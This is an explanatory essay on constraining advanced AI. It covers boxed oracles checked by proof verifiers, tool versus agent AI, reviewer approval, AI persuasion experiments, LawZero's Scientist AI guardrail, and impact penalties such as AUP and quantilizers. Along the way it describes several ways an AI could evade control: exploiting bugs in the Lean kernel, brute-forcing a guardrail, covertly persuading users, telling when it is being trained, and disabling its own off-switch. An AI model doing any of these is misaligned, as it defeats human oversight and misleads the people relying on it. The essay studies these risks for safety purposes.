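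Having the proof is far from understanding it. According to Torres, written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the argument, written with three AI systems, and it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which they could produce only because they had the original to rewrite.

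For software, a verdict is often enough. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, explains that once engineers have correctly stated what a program must do, in theory it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains. In practice the contents can matter, he notes, because engineers may have to adapt a proof when the code changes, and a very complicated proof can overwhelm the checker. Automating proofs could save a lot of work. The team that proved seL4, the core of an operating system, correct spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the program.

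A mathematician who has already written a paper is in a similar position. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using Lean with AI to verify his own results. He already knows the ideas, so he just needs to find out whether the results are correct.

### Asking the wrong question, and fooling the checker

Without the proof, people can inspect only the question, and writing a formal question is harder than it looks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no positive whole-number solutions when n is 3 or more. The Lean statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A box would always answer 0 to this question, and a careless user might conclude that the AI could not prove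 Fermat's theorem.

A question that is accidentally too easy causes more trouble, because the box answers 1. Buzzard looked at OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, about 290 of which came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. For the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure the formal statement is right. Buzzard had not met anyone who had checked them all carefully. Machine checking is still worth the effort, since three papers in the same release that had no Lean code were retracted because of a sign error.

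The verifier is also a target. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding flaws in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on whether a proof is valid. Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, as long as the underlying set theory is sound. Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under close human supervision.

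Breitner, who supervised that work, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. This is good news for mathematicians, but less comforting for anyone building a box to hold a hostile AI, since such an AI might wait for an important theorem before exploiting a bug. Anyone building such a box would also hesitate to let one Claude model write the checker for another's proofs. However, the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and other people's checkers also accepted the Riemann proof, so a false result would have had to get past all of them.

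### When a true theorem is a security problem

A correct answer to the right question can still be dangerous. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting lattice cryptography because they expect quantum computers to break older systems. The main result is a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices, whose regularities make encryption more efficient.

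The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time for a lattice of fixed rank (one measure of its size), which means that the number of steps grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is another measure of its size. With all constants set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, a factor of about 131,000. If the number of steps grew exponentially, like 2ⁿ, the same doubling would multiply it by 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Designers who rely on larger lattices for extra safety would therefore get much less of it than they thought. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's caution that the number of steps also grows exponentially with a power of the rank, so the practical effect depends on whether someone can reduce that growth.

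Nobody can use the attack today. CIRG, a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation against the current US standards than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also states that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. But CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements soon. It recommends that users choose the highest security level they can and build systems that let them switch schemes quickly. Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two of the standards.

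If cryptographers had asked Alice's box about this theorem, they would have learned that a fast quantum attack exists, but not how it works. Keeping the method secret has value, but the yes-or-no answer alone would have shown attackers where to look and given defenders a reason to change their plans. Something similar happened by accident. Before the paper was published, a cryptocurrency executive posted a cryptographic hash of its title, which works like a fingerprint, so that he could later prove he had known it. According to Aaronson, another person used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. The title named the type of algorithm and the lattices that it attacks.

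Other results in the same release helped defenders by strengthening the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give attackers fewer regularities to exploit. In both cases the theorems affected security because they were true, so a verifier that guarantees truth does not limit their effect. People have to limit it by deciding which questions to ask and who hears the answers.

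### Where cheap checking stops

Proofs are very easy to check, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention a verifier for ZF proofs that takes only 300 lines of code. Answers are also easy to check for programs and computer chips with a precise specification, for timetables, and for code-breaking, where a key can be tried on the file. In these fields an untrusted oracle can be useful under very tight restrictions.

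Answers in other fields are hard to check. A new drug needs trials that take years and may harm the people in them, and a new method for training AI needs expensive experiments. Nobody can write down the full standard for judging a peace treaty, a school curriculum, or whether an AI's goals are good.

Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, reacted to the Riemann proof by saying that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he feared included making better AI. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that such ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so an AI could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Either way, if an AI may give only answers that a machine can check, mathematicians lose the ideas in a proof, and diplomats lose nearly all of the AI's usefulness. Someone who wants help with a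 treaty has to read and judge the AI's reasoning, which makes the AI an adviser.

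## What changes if the AI gives advice and people carry it out?

An AI that only gives advice can explain a plan at whatever length is needed, and a person then decides whether to carry it out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, began arguing in 2011 that advanced AI should work this way, as what he called a tool AI. He expected it to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent. If he was right, people could bar an AI from nearly all external actions and lose little of its usefulness.

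### Calculate, then display or execute

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen quotes Karnofsky's case for tool AI at length before rejecting it. According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely intermediate results and other high-scoring actions. Programmers can turn either kind of program into the other if the calculation is a separate part of the program, as Karnofsky thought it was in most or all modern software.

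Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, because no part of it aims to make the driver follow its route. It might still misinterpret a question and rank the wrong route first.

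An oracle's makers keep it in a box because it might have goals of its own. Karnofsky thought a tool AI would have no such goals and so would not need a box.

What changes depends on how the program chooses what to display. Suppose a company asks for a plan to cut its costs. If the program prints its scores according to a fixed rule, it has no incentive to mislead. If it writes whatever summary is most likely to get the plan adopted, it is acting as an agent, because it chooses its words for their effect. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that even a program with no incentive to mislead may leave a drawback that matters to people out of its summary.

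Advice that many people follow also changes the world it describes. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. With 2,000 drivers on each route, the trip takes 65 minutes. Then a navigation app shows everyone a short cut that links the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. Each driver saves time by switching to it, until all 4,000 use both narrow roads and the trip takes 80 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, and people regularly accuse navigation apps of causing it. The app only gives advice, and it shows every driver the fastest route available.

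YouTube's recommender originally predicted which video a user would watch next. Engineers then retrained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its choices, so that it took account of what each recommendation led to. Although the system still only displayed a list of videos, the work's lead author, whom Branwen cites, said that it could "lead the users toward a different state" and called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

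### When people are the slow step

Branwen's economic objection is that a tool has to wait for people, so its users lose to rivals whose AI acts by itself. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the loss. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, and AI makes the rest s times faster, then

speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s).

The table applies this to a job in which approval by people originally takes 10% of the time, so h = 0.1.

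| How much faster AI makes the rest (s) | Speed-up of the whole job | People's share of the remaining time | Further speed-up from removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 12 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% | 112 times |

At first, removing the reviewers would make the job only 11% faster, and few firms would bother. Once AI does the rest 100 times faster, removing them would make the job twelve times faster. The reviewers work as quickly as before, but as AI improves, firms give up more speed by keeping them. In high-frequency trading, where a person might account for half the delay in a decision, the system could never become more than twice as fast while that person stayed.

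The law limits the speed-up of a single urgent decision more than that of a large volume of work. Ten reviewers can check ten plans at once, so a firm can raise its output by hiring more reviewers, although each plan still waits as long. People can also approve a week's work in a single review. If that cuts their share from 10% to 1%, the limit on the speed-up rises from 10 to 100, but each minute of review then has to cover ten times as much work.

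People may also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because a person on the other team made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

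Branwen adds that users want results. A driver wants to reach the destination, and directions are only a means to that. He accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, or stop it in places, but he expects the pressure toward agents to continue.

### Would an AI that may act also think better?

Karnofsky's proposal assumes that a tool could be as intelligent as an agent. Branwen also objects that it could not, because a system that chooses its own data, experiments and computation learns more from the same effort.

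Choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest dose that kills a bacterium, to the nearest thousandth of a gram, and knows it lies between 0 and 1 gram. Testing doses at random takes roughly 1,000 tests. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time halves the range, so ten tests are enough. In general, the number of tests falls from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Few problems are this simple, but Branwen gives many examples of the same kind of gain.

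Some things are close to impossible for an AI to learn unless it can choose its own actions. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess, sees the result and tries again can improve. Data from human experts lacks examples of terrible moves, because experts avoid them. Go programs that learned only from human games could respond badly to strategies so poor that no person would have played them.

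However, an AI would keep most of these advantages if its actions in the world were restricted. Branwen counts it as an action when a network decides which part of a picture to examine or how long to work on a question. Neither affects anything outside the computation, so a tool AI may do both. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict moves from human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself inside a computer. A self-modification ban would stop the AI from doing other things on his list to itself, such as choosing its own learning rate or architecture, but engineers or separate AI services can do them instead.

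An AI that only gives advice is at the greatest disadvantage when it needs experiments in the real world. Even then, a chemist can run the ten tests it suggests and type in the results. The AI has to wait for a person ten times, so this part of the objection is again about speed. The delay becomes severe when learning takes a million attempts. One recent result modestly supports Branwen's view. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that a model from Induction Labs, trained on experience it had found for itself, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of command-line tasks. But makers can let a model explore during training and still restrict it to advice afterwards.

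Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always choose only to communicate, and it can do better when acting helps.

He names two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it must operate long enough to make up for what it loses while learning. If the agent loses 100 units of value by testing a new kind of action, and the action then adds 2 units to each task, it recovers the loss after 50 tasks. It can't recover the loss if the test destroys the laboratory, because there are no later tasks.

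Branwen's proof also assumes that the measure of performance is what people want. If an agent pursues an imperfect proxy for that, it may serve people better with fewer options, as the chess agent would have without the option to reset its own goal. The proof shows that the best possible tool performs worse than the best possible agent, but a buyer has to choose between an actual tool and an actual agent. Karnofsky could accept that lower limit on performance, since he was offering less risk in exchange.

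### Does a person's approval make the plan safer?

Having people approve an AI's plans adds safety only if they reject bad plans more often than they spoil good ones. People check less as they come to trust a system, and they also lose the skill to check, much as drivers who always follow satellite navigation stop learning the roads.

Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 plans, of which ten are dangerous, and a careful reviewer catches nine of the ten, so one gets through. The makers then improve the tool until only one plan in 1,000 is dangerous. The reviewer now almost never sees a dangerous plan and catches it only 20% of the time, so an average of 0.8 dangerous plans get through per 1,000. The tool proposes a tenth as many dangerous plans as before, but the number that get through has fallen by only a fifth. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers' attention might fall by less. Makers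 could also keep reviewers alert by planting bad plans for them to find.

Some plans are too complex for even an alert reviewer to check. Companies that train language models already have this problem with the people who rate answers. According to Branwen, raters easily fall for text that is fluent but wrong, or that they could check only through extensive research. Long plans are even harder to check, because each step may look harmless even when the whole plan is harmful.

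Branwen also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a powerful search for the best plan may produce one that begins by acquiring more computing power and removing anyone who could interrupt. A person can refuse that plan if the tool displays it clearly, but a search that is allowed to manage its own computing resources might start on the plan before displaying anything. Karnofsky's safety argument therefore requires makers to restrict the calculating step as well as the final one.

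### How persuasive can an adviser be?

A reviewer's judgement also offers no protection if the AI can persuade the reviewer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

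| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

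A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Any operator could impose this kind of action restriction on an AI adviser, and here it removed about 30% of the persuasive effect. It would also make the adviser somewhat less useful, since a complicated plan may need a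 long explanation.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants' sense that their chat partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false. This is a particular problem for human approval, because people who cannot spot false claims in a chat about public policy will probably not spot them in a technical plan either, unless they have time and sources to check.

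Five to ten months later, the shift the AI had caused had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave people four weeks to get used to it, then divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

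Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed support by about 21 percentage points. The covert persuasion would have changed it by about 1 point, which is too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. This rarity only partly explains the small effect. Among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a brief remark in a conversation about something else isn't very persuasive. Users also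 rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

An AI adviser's position is closer to the open conversation. The user has asked about the decision at stake, so the AI can argue for one option immediately and at length without seeming out of place. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found offers little protection if someone approves an irreversible plan minutes after reading about it. A compulsory delay before approval might help, though neither experiment measured how much persuasion fades in a day or a week.

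In both experiments the researchers told the AI to persuade, so the results show what an adviser could do if it had a goal that depended on winning approval, but not whether it would have such a goal.

### An adviser without goals

Ordinary language models are trained in a way that favours winning approval. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces the problem to models first learning to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and then being rewarded for answers that raters approve of. Answers people want to hear often score better than true ones. A chatbot with no tools is therefore not quite what Karnofsky had in mind, because its makers have trained it to present answers in a way that pleases people.

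*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The paper suggests using it as a tool for scientists, an aid to research on safer AI, and a guardrail that checks what other AI agents are about to do.

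Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the training in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The central component of their design, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some context. The design has three main requirements.

1. **Labelled data.** Software rewrites each source as a record of who claimed what, and when. If someone posts online that a herb cures migraine, the Predictor learns that the person wrote this. Whether the herb works is a separate, unknown fact for it to estimate. Only such things as direct measurements and proven results enter the data as facts.
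2. **A fixed target.** Training pushes the Predictor towards the probabilities that follow from its data and starting assumptions by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. There is one right answer to each question, whether or not anyone likes it.
3. **No reward for consequences.** What happens after people use an answer never feeds back into training. The Predictor may forecast that a warning will cause a bank run, but training never favours it for causing or preventing one.

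LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, also wants the model to estimate what a person meant by an instruction and to treat that estimate as uncertain. Standard training would instead reward the model for a response that raters like.

A guardrail then compares the chance of harm if the system gives an answer with the chance if it stays silent. It blocks the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail blocks an answer that would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, because the log-odds rise by 2.3. It allows an answer that would raise the chance from 20% to 21%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.06, although the increase in probability is slightly larger. Since the rule allows larger increases in probability when harm is already likely than when it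 is rare, operators might want to cap the probability as well.

The same check can apply to another AI's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the likely consequences before the patch was installed, and independent checks would back it up. This guardrail also addresses Branwen's point about speed, because a fast program replaces the reviewer. But the whole system is then an agent, and people have given up the approval that made a tool AI attractive.

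Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Serious harm would get past the guardrail only if the Predictor underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and training does not favour any such pattern. For example, if a disaster required 40 particular errors and each had an independent one-in-two chance, all 40 would occur together about once in a trillion times. But a disaster that required only three would occur one time in eight, and real errors are rarely independent.

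The paper acknowledges that its proof leaves out several dangers. An honest Predictor may be wrong because it has too little data, and a malicious person may ask it for help. The labelling step is so far only a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. A propagandist's claim mislabelled as fact would distort everything the Predictor inferred from it.

Another difficulty is that the ban on feedback from consequences excludes much of the reinforcement learning that Branwen considers essential for hard problems. According to the 2025 proposal, however, a system can turn probabilities into good experimental designs without pursuing goals. This is plausible for the chemist's ten tests but less so for a skill like gripping an object.

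A guardrail also has to withstand agents that search for its mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous action in 10,000, and an agent tries 10,000 independent variations, the agent has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Operators would need to limit repeated attempts and treat a run of blocked proposals as a warning.

Nobody can yet measure how useful Scientist AI would be. The papers LawZero lists among its research set out the theory or test existing models, and none reports a trained Scientist AI. In one experiment, its researchers altered the internal signals of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could usually identify that sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Because one of the alterations resembles a technique used in training, the researchers suggest that a model might be able to tell when it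 is being trained. That ability would be a problem for anyone who judges a model by its behaviour in training, but the experiment is not evidence for or against Scientist AI.

The project has money for a serious attempt. LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA in July, and announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail.

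### Where advice is enough

An AI's advice keeps most of its value when carrying it out takes much longer than reviewing it. If an AI suggests a new drug, doctors still have to run trials. If a trial takes three years and experts spend two weeks deciding whether to start it, removing the experts would save a little over 1% of the time, and a bad decision could injure patients. The same reasoning applies to designing a bridge or choosing where to build a hospital, which people do rarely and at great expense. A mathematician who asks for ideas also loses little, because they want to read the answer anyway.

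Users have moved to agents where decisions are fast, numerous and individually low-stakes. Trading firms let programs place orders, and advanced chess players leave most of the moves to the machine. Military drones are more troubling because the stakes of each decision are high. Branwen reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and describes signs that operational pressure was leading the overseers to approve decisions with little scrutiny.

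A programming agent may make hundreds of small edits and test runs in an afternoon, and a programmer who had to carry out each one would lose most of the benefit of using it. Releasing the finished program to customers happens less often and matters more, so a person can approve that step without losing much time. A team can therefore let the agent act alone on small, reversible matters and have it only advise on large ones, provided the team can reliably tell how large an action's effects will be.

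## Can an AI act in the world under a limit on its effects?

Researchers have tried to build a limit on effects into the agent itself, so that people don't have to judge the size of each action's effects. The agent may then act as it likes as long as its effects stay small or ordinary. If this worked, an AI could do useful work at its own speed, and its makers would not have to list every harmful action in advance.

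### Comparing the world with the AI on and off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI a simple task and penalising it for changing anything else. The AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ (mu) sets how heavily impact counts. The task score has a ceiling, so an AI that makes paper clips cannot justify an enormous impact by making billions of them. The penalty has no ceiling.

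R compares two futures, one in which the AI is running and one in which it never switched on. To make the second possible, the makers could send the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then estimates how the world would probably look in each case.

A world with the AI always differs physically from one without it, because every action moves atoms and the differences spread. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe a world by a list of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on every listed fact count as the same. The list would need millions or billions of entries, so varied that an AI could not gain great power without changing some of them. Nobody has to measure them, since the AI only estimates how likely each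 outcome is with and without it.

Using estimates also means that accidental effects don't count against the limit. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter whose vote then decides an election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it, so each candidate's estimated chance of winning was about the same whether the AI was on or off.

In its simplest form, R is the largest change in probability that the AI makes to any one complete description of the world. This seems to understate some large effects. If a million descriptions are equally likely with the AI off, and a million entirely different ones are equally likely with it on, R is only one in a million, because no single probability has changed by more than that. Adding up the changes would reveal the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several other formulas, including one based on how much evidence a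 later observer would need to tell that the AI had ever been on.

People also have to decide which facts belong on the list. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, describes an AI that calculates that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. A low-impact AI therefore needs some information about what people value, though probably much less than an AI that pursues human values directly.

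### Getting a large benefit anyway

Many of the tasks people most want done would have large effects. A cure for cancer would change hospitals, pensions and populations, and R would include all of those changes. The makers could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this unsafe, because a single reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may even be no safe setting, because the news that the AI had done anything could affect economic policy or the future of AI.

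They prefer to exempt the benefit from the penalty R. The easiest way is to leave the content of one message out of R. R still discourages the AI from influencing the world by any other route, but the message can be as dangerous as an oracle's answer.

A more careful version exempts one intended result from the penalty. The AI recommends one of 1,000 shares. If the AI is off, a random device picks one instead. A year later, the makers announce whether the chosen share beat all the others. The AI must keep its impact small compared with a world in which the random pick won. Its owners get rich in both worlds, so the AI is not penalised for that, but it would be penalised for taking over the stock exchange. In effect, the AI raises the chance of something that could have happened by luck. The method works less well for results that are less likely to happen by luck. A random device would practically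 never print a working design for a fusion reactor, so the comparison world would itself be bizarre.

Another scheme uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each AI measures its impact on the assumption that the other is off. The laser would then miss, so supplying the correct coordinate would change very little. In reality both are on and the laser hits. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running, so it can't be used for robots that move around.

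### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of facts with a set of goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot whose designers have given it a slightly wrong goal. They can correct the goal later, but not if the robot has already broken the equipment. Broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one. A robot that preserves its ability to pursue many goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

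The agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, ∅ is doing nothing, and R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect on another goal, i, if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The fraction measures how much the action changes the agent's abilities, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty.

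A warehouse robot with two extra goals shows the effect of λ. The extra goals are to bring a crate to the door and to reach a charging point, and each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing now. A short route to its parcel earns a task reward of 1 but jams the crate in a corner, which lowers the value of the crate goal to 3. The fraction is then 7/20, or 0.35. A longer route earns 0.9 and lowers both values to 9.5, which makes the fraction 0.05.

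| λ | Short route | Long route | Doing nothing | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | Jams the crate |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0 | Jams the crate |
| 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0 | Goes the long way round |
| 20 | −6.00 | −0.10 | 0 | Stays where it is |

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five tiny grid worlds, using λ = 0.67 and 30 randomly generated extra goals. In most of the worlds, reaching the target ended the episode and made every extra goal worthless, so the fraction was 1 and the final reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished the task.

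| Test | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | AUP | Versions of the penalty that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | None |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | None |
| Correction | Disabling its own off-switch | Fails | Passes | Starting-state baseline; losses only; looking one step ahead |
| Offset | Saving a vase, then putting it back where it will break | Passes | Passes | Never-acted baseline |
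| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Starting-state baseline |

The baseline is the situation with which the agent compares the results of its action. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a pallet. An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted has a reason to undo its own good work. After earning its reward for saving a vase, it breaks the vase, because the vase would have broken if it had never acted. AUP makes a new comparison at every step, between acting now and doing nothing now. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach, also traces both faults to the baseline and recommends a stepwise one.

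Doing nothing is not always safe. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car on a bend, which will crash if it does nothing. Designers can choose another default, such as braking gently, but then they need to know a safe action for every situation. Undoing an effect can also be right, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, because an agent that does so can achieve more than one that people have shut down.

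### Many small steps

The off-switch also shows how a stepwise comparison can miss an effect that takes time. Suppose one of the extra goals gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, staying on for ever is worth 250. If the agent looks only one step ahead, disabling the switch now has a penalty of 1 before scaling, because an agent that waits can still disable it at the next step. If the action is instead compared with the shutdown that would follow if the agent kept doing nothing, the penalty is 250. The version that passed the test looked nine steps ahead.

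The formula penalizes slow growth less than sudden growth, because its fraction measures change relative to the agent's present abilities, which rise as it grows. An agent that multiplied all its abilities by 1,000 in one step would get a fraction of 999. If it raised them by 1% at a time, it would take about 694 steps, and the fractions would add up to only about 7. Designers could divide by a fixed number instead. In an otherwise unchanging world, the small penalties would then add up to at least as much as the large one.

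Several AIs can also have a large combined effect even if each one's effect is small. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch and worry about problems nobody has thought of yet.

### What the penalty cost in a larger game

Later work moved AUP from grids with a few dozen states to SafeLife, a game with billions. In SafeLife, cells live or die depending on their neighbours, and an agent can disturb a pattern just by walking past it. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, rewarded agents for building or removing certain patterns and separately measured the damage to green patterns, which the reward ignored. The penalty used a single extra goal, which a small neural network produced after training on observations from random exploration.

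| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Removing patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Building patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The agent gave up no reward on three of the four tasks. The team suspects that the penalty happened to guide the agents towards the task while they were still learning, though a penalty cannot raise a perfect agent's reward. The penalty's weight rose to 0.1 during training. In separate trials on the easy building task, a final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving entirely.

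These results are encouraging for a penalty that does not describe the green patterns. But the patterns are simple objects, and the agent could not build another agent. The penalty also affects only what an agent learns to do, so the agent can still make damaging mistakes during training.

### Picking at random from ordinary actions

A quantilizer limits how unusual an action may be, rather than how much it changes the world. Jessica Taylor proposed it for cases where an agent's score leaves out something its operators care about. *New paper* (2015), a summary by her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI that trades shares for profit without considering whether it will cause a market crash. A quantilizer starts with a trusted set of actions, each with a probability, such as the trades that human traders would make. It ranks these actions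 by score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

The guarantee takes three lines to prove. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted set, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer discards everything below the best fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. Therefore:

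- Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.
- Q(a)c(a) ≤ D(a)c(a)/q, because c(a) is not negative.
- Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a), adding up over all actions.

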